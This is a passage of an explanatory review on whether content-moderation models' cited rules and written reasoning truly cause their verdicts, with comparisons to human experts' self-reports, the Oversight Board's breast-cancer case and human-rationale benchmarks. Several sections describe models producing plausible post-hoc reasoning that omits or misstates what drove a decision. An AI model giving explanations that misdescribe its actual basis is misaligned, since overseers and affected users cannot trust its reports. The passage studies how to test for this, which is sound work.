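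Poor vision can also cause a low paired score. A model that fails to recognize a medical setting can't apply an exception for medical images, even if it interprets the policy perfectly. But poor vision alone would not explain why models with a reasonable F1 do much worse than chance on pairs.

The researchers trained their own model, PolicyShiftGuard-7B, partly on matched examples in which the image stayed the same and the policy changed. They penalized the model when its "unsafe" score was not sufficiently higher under the blocking policy than under the permissive one. Without that penalty, its average F1 fell from 76.9 to 59.2, and its paired score also fell. Together with the results on search agents, this suggests that developers have to train models directly to depend on the cited text. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so the comparison is only suggestive.

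### When the model already has a view

If the policy agrees with what the model would have decided anyway, correct verdicts can't show that the model used the policy. The informative cases are those where the policy conflicts with the decision the model would have made without it. *Alignment Inertia* (Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei, 2026) presents a measure based on such conflicts.

The researchers first asked a model whether to remove or allow each of 500 health claims, without giving it a policy. They then gave it either a looser policy, which allows unproven claims, or a stricter one, which requires removing any claim without clear mainstream medical support. They tested the looser policy only on claims the model had removed, and the stricter policy only on claims it had allowed. The override success rate is the share of these verdicts that changed.

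For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 69.4% under the looser policy and 10.2% under the stricter one. It seems an operator can easily make this model allow more but can barely make it remove more. Mistral-7B showed a much smaller gap, at 80.0% and 67.4%.

However, the rates are misleading because they count every changed verdict as a success, even where the new policy requires the old verdict. The dataset labels each claim as true, false, unproven or a mixture, and Barreto and colleagues state which verdict each policy requires for each label.

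| Label | Looser policy requires | Changed to "allow" | Stricter policy requires | Changed to "remove" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | Remove | 60.9% | Remove | 17.2% |
| Mixture | Allow | 84.6% | Remove | 16.1% |
| Unproven | Allow | 78.6% | Remove | 25.0% |
| True | Allow | 76.7% | Allow | 6.1% |

The looser policy still requires removing false claims, so the model was wrong to switch 60.9% of them to "allow", yet these mistakes raise the success rate. The stricter policy still allows true claims. Leaving 93.9% of them up was therefore correct, but it lowers the success rate.

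The false claims better show how the model responds to the stricter policy. The model allowed these claims when it had no policy, and it removed only 17.2% of them under the stricter policy, which required their removal. (The 25.0% for unproven claims comes from just four cases.) The model therefore usually fails to apply the stricter policy, but the headline figure of 10.2% makes this failure look more common than it is.

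The same problem affects what Barreto and colleagues conclude about further training. After they trained Llama on examples labelled according to a stricter hate speech policy, the override success rate fell from 48.0% to 21.3%, which they interpret as greater resistance. Most of the fall came from harmless posts, which that policy allows, so on the whole the model seems to have learned the policy better. The share of harmless posts that the model wrongly switched to "remove" fell from 37.4% to 5.1%, while the rate for hateful posts stayed at 75.0% and the rate for offensive ones fell from 87.5% to 79.2%.

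An operator could fix the measure, and make it more useful for checking citations, by counting only cases in which the new policy and the model's original verdict disagree. If a platform loosened a rule and its model kept removing the same posts under it, the rule would no longer support those citations, and the earlier citations would be in doubt too.

### Removing rule 2 from the Norland policy

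Suppose the engineer deletes rule 2 and runs the model on the Norland post again. The score falls from 0.92 to 0.90. The platform removes posts that score 0.90 or more, so it still removes this one.

The post would therefore have been removed even without the text of rule 2, although its author was told that it came down under that rule. The citation still has support in the sense that the rule describes the words she quoted, but the test gives no reason to think that the rule determined the outcome.

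The engineer should report the score as well as the decision, because the decision also depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.91, deleting rule 2 would have kept the post up, and the test would seem to show that the rule was decisive, even though deleting it would still change the score by only 0.02. A change that small might also come from shifting the positions of the other rules, which she could check by deleting an unrelated rule.

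The model may have used rule 2 even though deleting it didn't change the decision. Suppose rule 3 prohibits insulting people because of their nationality. It also covers the mayor's words, so the model could apply it when rule 2 is missing. Word deletion had the same problem with "rats" and "vermin", where each word looked unimportant because the other could replace it. Alternatively, the model may have learned in training to remove such posts and may need neither rule. Deleting both rules, rather than only rule 2, can distinguish these explanations.

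| Rules removed | Score if rule 3 is a substitute | Score if the model relies on its training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Rule 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Rule 3 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Rules 2 and 3 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

If the results matched the middle column, the removal would depend on at least one of the two rules being present. The engineer still couldn't tell how much each rule had contributed in the original run. The model may have relied only on rule 2, using rule 3 only when rule 2 was missing, or it may have used both. Wallat and colleagues' condition for a faithful citation allows for this, since a model that loses its cited source may use other evidence instead.

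Testing combinations of rules soon requires many tests. A policy with 29 rules has 406 pairs, and three or more rules may overlap. An engineer would probably start with rules that look related to a person, although a model may connect rules that don't.

If the model cites rule 3 in the new run, once rule 2 is gone, that is consistent with rule 3 acting as a substitute. If it still cites rule 2, it is probably repeating a learned pattern. The engineer has to leave the number 2 vacant, because if she renumbers the rules, rule 3 becomes rule 2 and the two results look the same.

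None of this tests rule 5, which matters more to the author because it should have protected her post. Deleting rule 5 would not help much, because a score that stayed at 0.92 could mean either that the model ignored the exception or that it wrongly treated the post as outside it. A better test would reword the exception so that it clearly covers her post, for example by adding that users may repeat a politician's insult when they call for the politician to resign. If the score then fell well below 0.90, the model can apply an exception that spells out her case, and the original wording may have been too vague for it. If the score barely moved, the model is probably giving the exception little or no weight here.

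### Written reasoning

Some guardrail models write out their reasoning before the verdict. For the Norland post, a model might write that the text compares people to rats because of their nationality, that rule 2 prohibits this, and that the post should therefore come down. This looks like a record of how the rule led to the decision. There are several ways to check the reasoning, but most don't test whether the rule affected the decision.

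*ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) scores written reasoning on policy grounding, which is whether the reasoning applies the policy correctly to the text, and decision entailment, which is whether the verdict follows from the reasoning. The overall consistency score is a weighted average of the two. The checks catch errors such as a model writing that a post's author is quoting the mayor to condemn him and then removing the post anyway, or identifying a clear threat and then returning "safe".

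In both checks, the evaluator is given only the policy, the text, the reasoning and the verdict, so it can tell whether they fit together but not whether the reasoning produced the verdict. A skilled writer who was given the verdict in advance could get a perfect score. To make their training examples, the researchers gave a teacher model the correct verdict, had it write reasoning to match, and kept the results that scored well for consistency. This high-scoring reasoning is post-rationalization by the definition used here.

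Wang and colleagues note that a model may learn to write plausible reasoning while its decisions come from partly separate internal processes. To address this, they add a training stage. They look for the parts of the model that contribute most to writing the reasoning and to choosing the verdict, and train the model to keep the activity of these parts close to a pattern taken from examples with high consistency scores.

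The consistency score can't show whether this works. DPO, a rival training method that teaches a model to prefer some outputs over others, scored 9.65 for consistency on requests to chatbots, compared with 9.36 for ConsisGuard. Wang and colleagues say that such methods improve surface consistency but do less to reduce the internal mismatch. If they are right, the model with the higher score had the weaker link between reasoning and verdict. However, their measure of the internal link only compares patterns of activity. It does not test whether different reasoning would have changed the verdict.

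Other scores are designed to measure faithfulness, but they don't always agree. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) ranked models' explanations of their own answers with two published faithfulness measures and found that the two can disagree substantially about which are the most faithful. The choice of measure therefore affects the result, as it does for explanations that highlight words.

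Their study also shows that an explanation can be useful to a model without describing any decision the model made. The researchers wanted worked examples that would help a model answer new questions, and they chose questions that the model had got wrong. They then had the model write an explanation for the correct answer to each question. On average, these explanations helped more than the ones it had written for its own wrong answers.

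There is better evidence on whether written reasoning describes what led to an answer. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) summarizes studies from 2023 to 2025 that test this. In some, models left out factors that had affected their answers. In others, models ignored details they had written themselves, or learned to give accurate answers after writing irrelevant text.

Levy and colleagues conclude that a model's written reasoning does not faithfully explain how it reaches its answer. The studies, as they describe them, support the slightly weaker claim that the reasoning can be badly incomplete or misleading and that a reader can't tell when. Even so, the reasoning can't be treated as a record of the decision.

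The reasoning may still have an effect. A language model produces text in small pieces and carries only the text so far from one step to the next. Levy and colleagues compare this to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses her memory every ten seconds. She can read the board and add one word before she forgets again. Her notes are essential to the solution, but they leave out most of the thinking she does between words. She might also use abbreviations that mean something different to her than to an onlooker.

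So written reasoning can help cause a verdict without explaining it. The sentence "Rule 2 applies" may make the model more likely to choose removal, even if the model wrote it only because it had seen the word "rats". A reader would learn about an intermediate step but be misled about what led to it.

Guardrail research from 2026 is consistent with this, though it was not designed to test it. Writing out reasoning evidently changed some general-purpose models' verdicts in a useful way, making them more responsive to the policy. It raised Qwen3-4B's flip rate in the rule removal test from 64% to 82%, though the doubts about that measure apply here too. It also raised Qwen3.5-4B's paired score on PolicyShiftBench from 4.4 to 17.8.

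But the improvement may not come from the readable words. Li and colleagues trained their own guardrail, LPG-4B, to replace the written analysis with ten internal steps that never become text. On a benchmark of policy violations, it was right 72.2% of the time, less than one percentage point below a version that wrote out its reasoning. The same model without the internal steps was right 68.1% of the time, so the steps provided most of the benefit of written reasoning. LPG-4B still names the rules it finds broken, but its users would need the same removal tests to find out whether a cited rule affected the decision.

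An engineer can test written reasoning by editing it. She could take the model's reasoning about the Norland post, change the sentence that applies rule 2 to say that the author is condemning the comparison, and let the model continue from there. If the model still returned "remove", that sentence had little influence on the verdict. If it returned "allow", the sentence mattered, but she would have to change the post itself to learn why the model had written the original sentence. If replacing "mayor" with "farmer" in the post reversed the verdict, and neither run's reasoning mentioned the speaker's job, she would have found a cause that the reasoning left out.

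## What experts can report about decisions

People also leave causes out of their explanations. If a human moderator had removed the Norland post, she could tell its author why, but her account would need checking too.

Experts may explain their own decisions or a model's. A moderator explaining her own decision may remember something of how she made it. When she reviews a removal that a model made, she has only the post, the rules and whatever the operator tells her about the system. Nearly all the research on experts' reports concerns their own decisions.

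### Three ways to study a person's reasons

The simplest method is to interview the expert after the decision. A researcher asks a moderator why she removed a post, and she answers from memory, perhaps filling gaps with what seems likely.

In the second method, thinking aloud, she says whatever comes to mind while she works. For the Norland post, she might say "rats", then "it's the mayor who said it", then "she wants him out". The researcher gets a record of what she noticed and in what order, but not of how much each thing affected her decision.

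Policy capturing relies on her decisions as well as her words. The researcher gives her several hundred posts that differ in known ways, records what she does with each, and fits a formula to the results:

tendency to remove = b₀ + b₁ × (animal comparison) + b₂ × (nationality) + b₃ × (attribution to someone else) + b₄ × (spelling mistakes)

Each factor is 1 if the post has it and 0 if not, and the fitted weights b₁ to b₄ show how much each factor shifts her decisions. This formula describes decisions across many posts, unlike LIME's. She then reports how much weight she thinks she gave each factor. The closer her reported weights are to the fitted ones, the better her self-insight. In this invented example, each column gives the size of the weights as shares of 100, ignoring whether a factor counts for or against removal.

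| Factor | Weight she reports | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Animal comparison | 30 | 55 |
| Nationality | 20 | 15 |
| Attribution to someone else | 50 | 20 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0 | 10 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.35. She believes she cares most about who made the insulting remark, but the animal comparison affects her decisions far more. Spelling also influences her somewhat, though she would probably deny it.

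The fitted weights are only estimates. If she always checks first whether the author is quoting someone, and reads the rest of the post only if the author isn't, a formula that adds up weights will misdescribe how she decides. A low correlation could then reflect the researcher's choice of formula rather than her lack of self-insight.

### What people get wrong

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment they ran in shops under the guise of a consumer survey. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passersby which pair was the best quality, and then why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, virtually everyone said no. More sensible reasons,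 such as knit or sheerness, could not explain the preference because the pairs did not differ in either.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that a pair's position may have been only one of several causes of their choices. The experiment also can't show which shoppers were influenced by position. Some would have chosen the same pair wherever it lay, so their denials were accurate.

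To explain such errors, Nisbett and Wilson propose that people asked about their reasons judge what would plausibly cause such a decision, rather than remembering how they decided. An outsider could make that judgment equally well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a long job application from a woman who wanted to work as a crisis counsellor. They varied five facts about her, such as whether she was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Readers rated the applicant on four qualities and reported how each fact had affected each rating. Outsiders who never saw the application guessed the effects from one-line descriptions of the facts.

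| Quality rated | Correlation of readers' reports with the true effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers accurately reported what influenced their judgments of intelligence, where everyone knows that good grades should count, but their reports on the other three qualities were close to useless. On all four qualities, they largely agreed with people who had read nothing.

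Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. A platform could apply this standard by asking the moderator's colleagues what usually leads people to remove posts like the Norland one. If they gave the same account as she did, even a correct account would not show that she had special knowledge of her own decision.

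The job application study, however, cannot show what influenced any individual reader. Its correlations compare group averages over only five facts, and each reader saw only one version of the application. Some readers may therefore have had insight that does not show in the averages.

Petter Johansson and colleagues found a more striking failure, which they call choice blindness. *People confabulate with high confidence* describes their experiments, in which participants choose the more attractive of two faces and then justify their choice. On some trials, the experimenters lead participants to believe they chose the face they had rejected, and the participants explain why that face is more attractive. Researchers have since found the same effect in economic decisions, political preferences and moral judgments.

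On those trials, participants can't be remembering the reasons for their choice, since they chose the other face. Similarly, a moderator whose records wrongly showed that she had removed the Norland post might fluently defend the removal. But the experiments don't show that people also invent reasons for choices they really made. Someone holding the wrong photograph may just be describing what she likes about it.

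The philosophy paper *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misread the stocking experiment. According to the paper, introspection is about the process of deciding, whereas the sceptics test whether people know the psychological causes of that process. A shopper might know that she compared the pairs and came to prefer the last one without knowing that its position helped produce the preference. This may be a good defence of introspection, but it doesn't much help the person who wrote the Norland post. She wants to know what caused the removal, and an accurate description of the moderator's thinking might not include that cause.

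### When reports are sound

Ericsson and Simon (1980) argue in *Verbal Reports as Data* that the accuracy of a report depends on how the researcher obtains it. In their model, people can report information they paid attention to and still hold in short-term memory. If they are asked about something they never paid attention to, they have to infer an answer, and many of the inaccurate reports in the literature are inferences of this kind.

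The best time to ask is therefore during the task or immediately after it. The researcher should ask what the person was thinking about in a particular case, not how she generally makes such decisions. The question should also contain nothing from which she could construct an answer. Ericsson and Simon criticize one study that Nisbett and Wilson cite, in which the experimenter told people they had accepted more electric shock than average and asked why they supposed that was. People can answer such a question without trying to remember anything.

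Under good conditions, people's reports can match their behaviour very closely. In one card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon review, people stated the rule they were following on each trial and placed all but 11 of 34,408 cards according to it. Stating a rule just before acting may commit a person to following it, so the result probably overstates how well people can report rules they have not just announced.

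The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to and can often describe the intermediate results of their thinking. Both sides could therefore believe a moderator who says she noticed the words "The mayor said", though noticing them doesn't show that they affected her decision.

Experience can make this kind of report harder to obtain. Ericsson and Simon found that people report less about processes that have become automatic through repetition. A new moderator who works through the rules one by one may have a lot to say about the Norland post, while one with ten years' experience may recognize the type of post at once and have little to report except the result. People also omit things that they used, so if a moderator never mentions "rats" while thinking aloud, the word may still have influenced her decision.

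### Comparing reported and fitted weights

Nisbett and Wilson discuss Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein's 1971 review of policy capturing studies. Most of the studies were of clinical psychologists diagnosing patients or stockbrokers assessing shares. Every study that allowed a comparison found serious discrepancies between the weights the experts reported and the weights fitted to their decisions, though almost all found some correspondence.

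Part of the gap between stated and fitted weights may come from asking people to put their policies into numbers. Around 1990, Reilly and Doherty instead showed people several sets of fitted weights and asked them to pick out their own. Many could, which suggests that people know more about their own policies than their stated weights show.

The most thorough recent test had much more favourable results, at least for everyday choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or pairs of films. Each option had nine attributes, such as a home's size or the quality of a film's plot. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and whether they had used any of three shortcuts, such as considering only one attribute.

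Morris and colleagues fitted several models to each person's choices, whereas much earlier research had assumed that everyone adds up weighted attributes. They found that only 40% of participants used the full weighted sum. The first two columns of results below are from separate experiments on homes.

| Measure | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
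| The same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Share who reported their whole method correctly (chance is 17%) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

These results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the experiments on homes to 147 decision scientists, whose predictions of the correlation averaged 0.44.

The study also applied something close to Nisbett and Wilson's standard. A second group of participants each saw all of one person's choices and earned a bonus for working out that person's weights. Their correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below those of the people who had made the choices. People evidently knew something about their own decisions that these observers couldn't learn from seeing their choices, which is strong evidence against the view that self-reports are only plausible guesses.

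These figures don't apply directly to moderators. The participants were members of the public, the experimenters had told them beforehand to pay attention to how they chose, and they could see every relevant attribute. They also rated only the attributes the researchers had listed, so the study doesn't show that people would notice an unlisted influence, such as the position of the stockings. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be especially unlikely to notice effects of order and contrast. A moderator who had just read ten vicious posts might judge the Norland post differently from one who had just read ten harmless ones, and neither would be likely to mention the earlier posts.

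Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits Morris and colleagues measured predicted it, including how insightful people considered themselves. A platform therefore can't find its most self-aware moderators by asking which ones feel confident about their reasons.

### Good judgment with a poor explanation

An expert may make excellent decisions and still be unable to explain them. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein tried to reconcile research that was sceptical of expert intuition with research that admired it. They agreed that an intuitive judgment should be trusted only if the environment is regular enough to be predictable and the expert has had a proper opportunity to learn its regularities. How certain the expert feels is not a reliable guide to whether the judgment is correct.

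A group of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests did. When researchers asked how, the nurses at first couldn't say. The researchers then took them through specific past incidents in detail and identified signs the nurses had used, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers built a training course on them.

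Such interviews can recover knowledge that a direct question would miss. But the resulting account is partly the researchers' inference, and Kahneman and Klein say that one cannot expect decision makers to explain accurately why they decided as they did. Researchers could also check the nurses' signs independently, since a later blood test shows whether a baby has an infection.

Moderation has no equivalent of the blood test. Whether the Norland post breaks the policy depends on how the platform interprets its own rules, so a moderator learns mainly whether reviewers and appeal teams agree with her. She can become very skilled at predicting their decisions. But if they all misread rule 5 in the same way, she will learn from their feedback to misread it too.

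Human decisions also contain noise that no account of the expert's policy can explain. Kahneman and Klein discuss a study in which 29 clinicians used a personality test to diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic. The researcher fitted a formula to some of each clinician's diagnoses and applied it to new cases. Each formula was almost always more accurate than its clinician, because it applied the clinician's weights consistently. In the same way, a moderator who removes the Norland post on Monday might have kept it on Thursday. If so, her reasons may describe her general policy well without explaining why she removed this post.

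### Rubrics and highlighted passages

Experts often record their reasons on a form by choosing a category and marking the passage that supports it. Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026), in *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, tested such records in education. They collected 400 grading traces from 10 expert tutors who had marked 100 narrative essays. Each trace included the tutor's rubric assignments, which place the essay under set criteria, and evidence spans, which are the passages the tutor cited.

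The researchers turned each trace into a structured record from which they could reconstruct the score, then removed one component at a time. Reconstructed scores changed substantially without the rubric information but hardly at all without the cited passages. Talsania and colleagues suggest that tutors may cite passages mainly to justify a score they have already decided on.

That is possible, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because the researchers changed the record of the decision, not the essay the tutor read. Suppose a tutor rates an essay highly for description because of one vivid paragraph, and then cites that paragraph. If the record still contains the high rating, deleting the citation may not change the reconstructed score, even though the paragraph caused the rating. Rubric ratings are also much closer to being components of a score than quotations are, so you would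 expect removing them to change the reconstructed score more.

To test whether the paragraph mattered, a researcher would need tutors to grade the essay with and without it, ideally different tutors for each version so that nobody remembers the original. The same applies to a moderator's record that lists rule 5 and highlights "He should resign." The highlight shows which words she considered good support, but only her decisions on posts with and without that sentence could show whether it influenced her. Researchers also use such highlights as a standard for judging machine explanations.

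### Moderators who must follow a code

According to *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025), large platforms mostly do not allow frontline moderators any discretion. They write policies for these moderators as black-and-white codes, so that hundreds or thousands of people will make the same decision about the same post. Teams with a broader understanding of the platform's priorities handle the difficult cases, but they have time for only a tiny fraction of them. The paper gives no data or source for the claim about discretion, and its two lead authors work for Zentropi, which developed the moderation model the paper presents. Still, the claim fits the need for consistency at that scale.

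A moderator who works under such a code may be able to explain a removal only by citing the policy. The author learns no more from "I removed it under rule 2" than from the model's notice.

The moderator's citation might still be more faithful than the model's. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be accurate about their reasons when their group has clear rules about what should lead to what, and gives regular feedback on whether members follow them. In their view, clinicians and stockbrokers had some idea of their own weights because they remembered the rules they had learned in training, and they could have reported the same weights before seeing a single case. A moderator who follows her instructions closely can likewise be right about the cause of her decision without any insight into her own thinking.

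The instruction she followed may also differ from the rule the author can read. Suppose the platform's internal guide limits rule 5 to insults in quotation marks. The Norland post reports the mayor's words without them, so the moderator removes it. If she cites only the public rule, "rule 2", she omits the instruction that decided the case. "No quotation marks" would be accurate, but the author may never have seen that requirement and could reasonably object that rule 5 doesn't contain it. Whoever wrote the guide would have to give the reasons for the requirement.

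Doshi-Velez and colleagues also note that having to explain a decision can change it, for better or worse. A moderator who knows she must justify each removal may choose the outcome that is easiest to defend under the code. This would make her explanation more accurate but might make her decision worse.

### Reviewing a machine's decision

An expert who reviews a model's decision can usually work out which rule applies, but not why the model went wrong, because she has no memory of how the model reached the decision.

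The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, was in this position in its case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity, decided in January 2021. A user in Brazil had posted a picture on Instagram, with a title in Portuguese, to raise awareness of breast cancer. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of them with uncovered nipples. An automated system removed it for breaking the rule on adult nudity. After the Board chose the case, the company, then still called Facebook, said the removal had been a mistake and restored the post. It argued that there was nothing left to decide, but the Board ruled anyway.

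The Board found an inconsistency by reading the company's rules. Facebook's Community Standards allowed uncovered nipples for educational or medical purposes, including breast cancer awareness, so the post should have stayed up, but Instagram's shorter guidelines didn't mention that exception. An engineer who tested only the classifier would not have discovered this. The Board told the company to add the exception to Instagram's guidelines and to make clear that the Community Standards take precedence when the two conflict.

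The Board's knowledge of the system came from the company, which said that software had detected and removed the post without human involvement and had failed to recognize the words "breast cancer" in the picture. This account is plausible, but it doesn't establish whether the system would have kept the same picture with an English title or removed any picture with that many nipples, whatever the text said. Running both versions would help to distinguish these possibilities, but only someone with access to the system could do that. The Board also recommended that the company regularly audit a representative sample of automated removals. Unlike a single case, such an audit could reveal whether the software makes the same mistake repeatedly.

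Access to a model's internals might not give an expert a reliable account in words. Anthropic developed natural language autoencoders, in which one network describes a model's internal state in English and another tries to rebuild the state from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can identify a state without correctly explaining what the state does. For example, "the author is quoting an insult" might reliably identify the state that the Norland post produces, even if that state never lowers the violation score. To test whether the state affects the score, an engineer would have to change the state and see whether the score changed.

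On appeal, it is easy to confuse reviewing a decision with making one. Suppose a human reviewer upholds the removal of the Norland post, and the platform sends her reasons to the author. At best, they explain why she would remove the post, but the author may take them as the reasons it was originally removed.

The reviewer's decision may not be independent of the model's either. In a study that Nisbett and Wilson describe, students estimated how people on average would behave in three experiments, after learning how one person had behaved. This information affected some estimates heavily and others not at all, but the students reported relying on it to the same moderate degree each time. A reviewer who sees the model's score of 0.92 before she reads the post may be similarly unable to say how much it influenced her.

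Suppose the reviewer restores the Norland post under rule 5. This corrects the decision but doesn't explain the model's error. If she adds that the model "missed the quotation", she is guessing, much as the outsiders in the job application study guessed how facts would affect readers they had never met. Her guess probably comes from experience of how people misread posts, and a model may fail in other ways. This one may have misread rule 5 or used no rule at all, and she would write the same note in either case.

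Adding her decision to the model's training data might not show the platform which error the model had made. The model might then get this post right for another bad reason, such as learning that posts about mayors are harmless.

Her expertise would be more useful in designing the tests. She knows how people report an insult they object to, such as by writing "he actually called them rats" or posting a screenshot with the caption "disgusting". She can write versions of the post that rule 5 clearly protects and closely matched versions that it doesn't. An engineer can then run them all and see where the model's decisions differ from hers.

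## Human rationales as a standard for machine explanations

To grade machine explanations, researchers collect highlights like the moderator's from many people. An explanation gets a higher plausibility score the more its words overlap with the words people highlighted. The same set of highlights can be used to grade explanations from any number of models.

### How highlights become a reference

Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) presented *HateXplain* as the first dataset to bring this practice to hate speech. *X-MuTeST* (2026), which adds highlights for Hindi and Telugu, still describes it as one of the few such resources in English.

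The HateXplain team hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Three workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. If the majority chose hateful or offensive, two or three workers highlighted the words that could justify that label. They highlighted between five and six words per post on average, and posts averaged about 23 words.

The researchers turned each person's highlights into a row of numbers, with a 1 for each highlighted word and a 0 for every other word, and averaged the rows. Suppose three people highlight the Norland post. All three mark "rats", two mark "people", two mark "Norland" and one marks "mayor". The averages for those words are 1, 0.67, 0.67 and 0.33. Many later studies keep only the words that at least half of the annotators marked, here "people", "Norland" and "rats".

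These highlights are justifications for a label, not reports of what influenced the person who chose it. In some cases a different worker did the highlighting. Doubts about whether people know their own reasons therefore don't apply to the highlights, but the highlights show only what people consider good grounds for the label.

HateXplain also has no highlights for normal posts. Someone who applied rule 5 to the Norland post would have called it acceptable and marked nothing. The reference therefore comes only from people who think the post breaks the policy, and it omits words such as "The mayor said", which count in the author's favour.

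### Measuring the match

The simplest measure is intersection over union, often shortened to IoU:

intersection over union = number of words in both rationales / number of words in either

Token F1 combines precision, the share of the model's words that people marked, with recall, the share of the people's words that the model marked:

token F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the model's rationale is "rats", one word is in both rationales and three are in at least one, so the overlap is 1/3. Precision is 1 because people also marked "rats", but recall is 1/3 because they marked three words, so token F1 is 0.5.

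| Model's rationale | Intersection over union | Token F1 | Overlap above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rats" | 0.33 | 0.50 | No |
| "rats", "Norland" | 0.67 | 0.80 | Yes |
| "people from Norland are rats" | 0.60 | 0.75 | Yes |
| "rats", "mayor" | 0.25 | 0.40 | No |

The last column matters because researchers usually turn overlap into a yes-or-no result before they combine results across posts. A rationale counts as a match if its overlap exceeds 0.5, and the resulting score for the dataset is called IoU F1. By this measure, "rats" alone fails, just as "He should resign." would, but adding "Norland" makes it a full match. Papers don't always define IoU F1 the same way. Muscato and colleagues describe the threshold in their main text, but the formula in their appendix omits it and is mathematically identical to token F1.

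The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, uses the whole attribution, so the engineer doesn't have to choose k. She ranks all the words by importance and records precision and recall at each rank. Suppose the order starts with "rats", "Norland", "mayor" and "people". At the three words that people marked, precision is 1, 1 and 3/4. Averaging these, a common way to estimate the area, gives 0.92. The same attribution can therefore score 0.92 on one plausibility measure and 0.33 on another.

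The rationale "rats" did well on both deletion tests, and its low overlap with human rationales doesn't show that it misdescribes the model. People mark "people" and "Norland" because a complete case under rule 2 needs a target, but the model may need only the insult.

Mathew and colleagues measured both properties and found that the best explanations on one were often not the best on the other. Among ten combinations of model and explanation method, a small recurrent network trained on the highlights had the highest AUPRC (0.841) but the second-lowest comprehensiveness (0.281). LIME explanations of BERT, a larger language model also trained on the highlights, had the highest comprehensiveness (0.500) but an AUPRC of only 0.722.

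### Training a model to highlight like a person

Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, pursued the match much more directly. BERT has 144 attention heads, each of which distributes its attention over the words of a post. Their method, supervised rational attention, selects one head and penalizes it for differing from the human highlights:

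training loss = classification error + α × mismatch between the head's attention and the highlights

The penalty applies only to posts labelled hateful or offensive. When α rose from 0 to 100, the strongest setting, IoU F1 on HateXplain rose from 0.019 to 0.572 and token F1 from 0.122 to 0.678. The model's classification score (macro F1) hardly changed, from 0.671 to 0.694.

Eilertsen and colleagues report comprehensiveness and sufficiency only for α = 10, where IoU F1 was 0.539. Comprehensiveness was 0.417, slightly worse than the 0.447 that Mathew and colleagues found for attention in BERT without the highlights. Sufficiency was −0.013, slightly better than the earlier 0.057. So the explanations became much more like people's, while their fidelity scores changed little. The comparison is rough, because the earlier figures come from a different part of BERT, and there are no fidelity scores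 for the setting with the greatest overlap.

This result is unsurprising because training changes what one head attends to, and the other 143 can still carry the information that decides the label. When the researchers tried each of the 12 heads in the same layer, all learned to highlight about equally well. Training can apparently add human-looking highlights to almost any head, whether or not the decision depends on it.

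One of their examples is a friendly post that uses a reclaimed slur, which the dataset labels as normal. The model correctly classified it as non-offensive, but the head put 99% of its attention on the slur. A model could plausibly give the most weight to a doubtful word and still classify the post as non-offensive, but the basis for that result would then be the other words, which the explanation leaves out. The head was trained only on highlights from hateful and offensive posts, so it may have learned to find words that people mark in such posts, regardless of the classifier's output.

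In Portuguese, the explanations had a token F1 of 0.745 and a comprehensiveness of 0.454. LIME explanations of the same language model, trained without the highlights, had a lower token F1 (0.670) but a higher comprehensiveness (0.909). The LIME figures come from an earlier study that used a sample of the offensive comments, so part of the gap may be due to the difference in data.

### Legal experts and extracted passages

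High fidelity does not guarantee that experts will accept an explanation either. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. They then used two methods, MaRC and ISR, to extract the passages behind its predictions. MaRC searches for short passages that preserve the prediction when kept and weaken it when removed. ISR tries several attribution methods on each case and chooses the rationale that changes the model's output most.

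| Method | Normalized sufficiency (higher is better) | Normalized comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Cases where the passages failed both expert tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 0.25 | 0.45 | Not judged |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 9 of 10 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 7 of 10 |

MaRC's lead on the fidelity scores is less impressive because MaRC searches for nearly the same properties that raise those scores. On ROAR, which removes words and retrains the model, ISR did better than MaRC, but neither was the best method.

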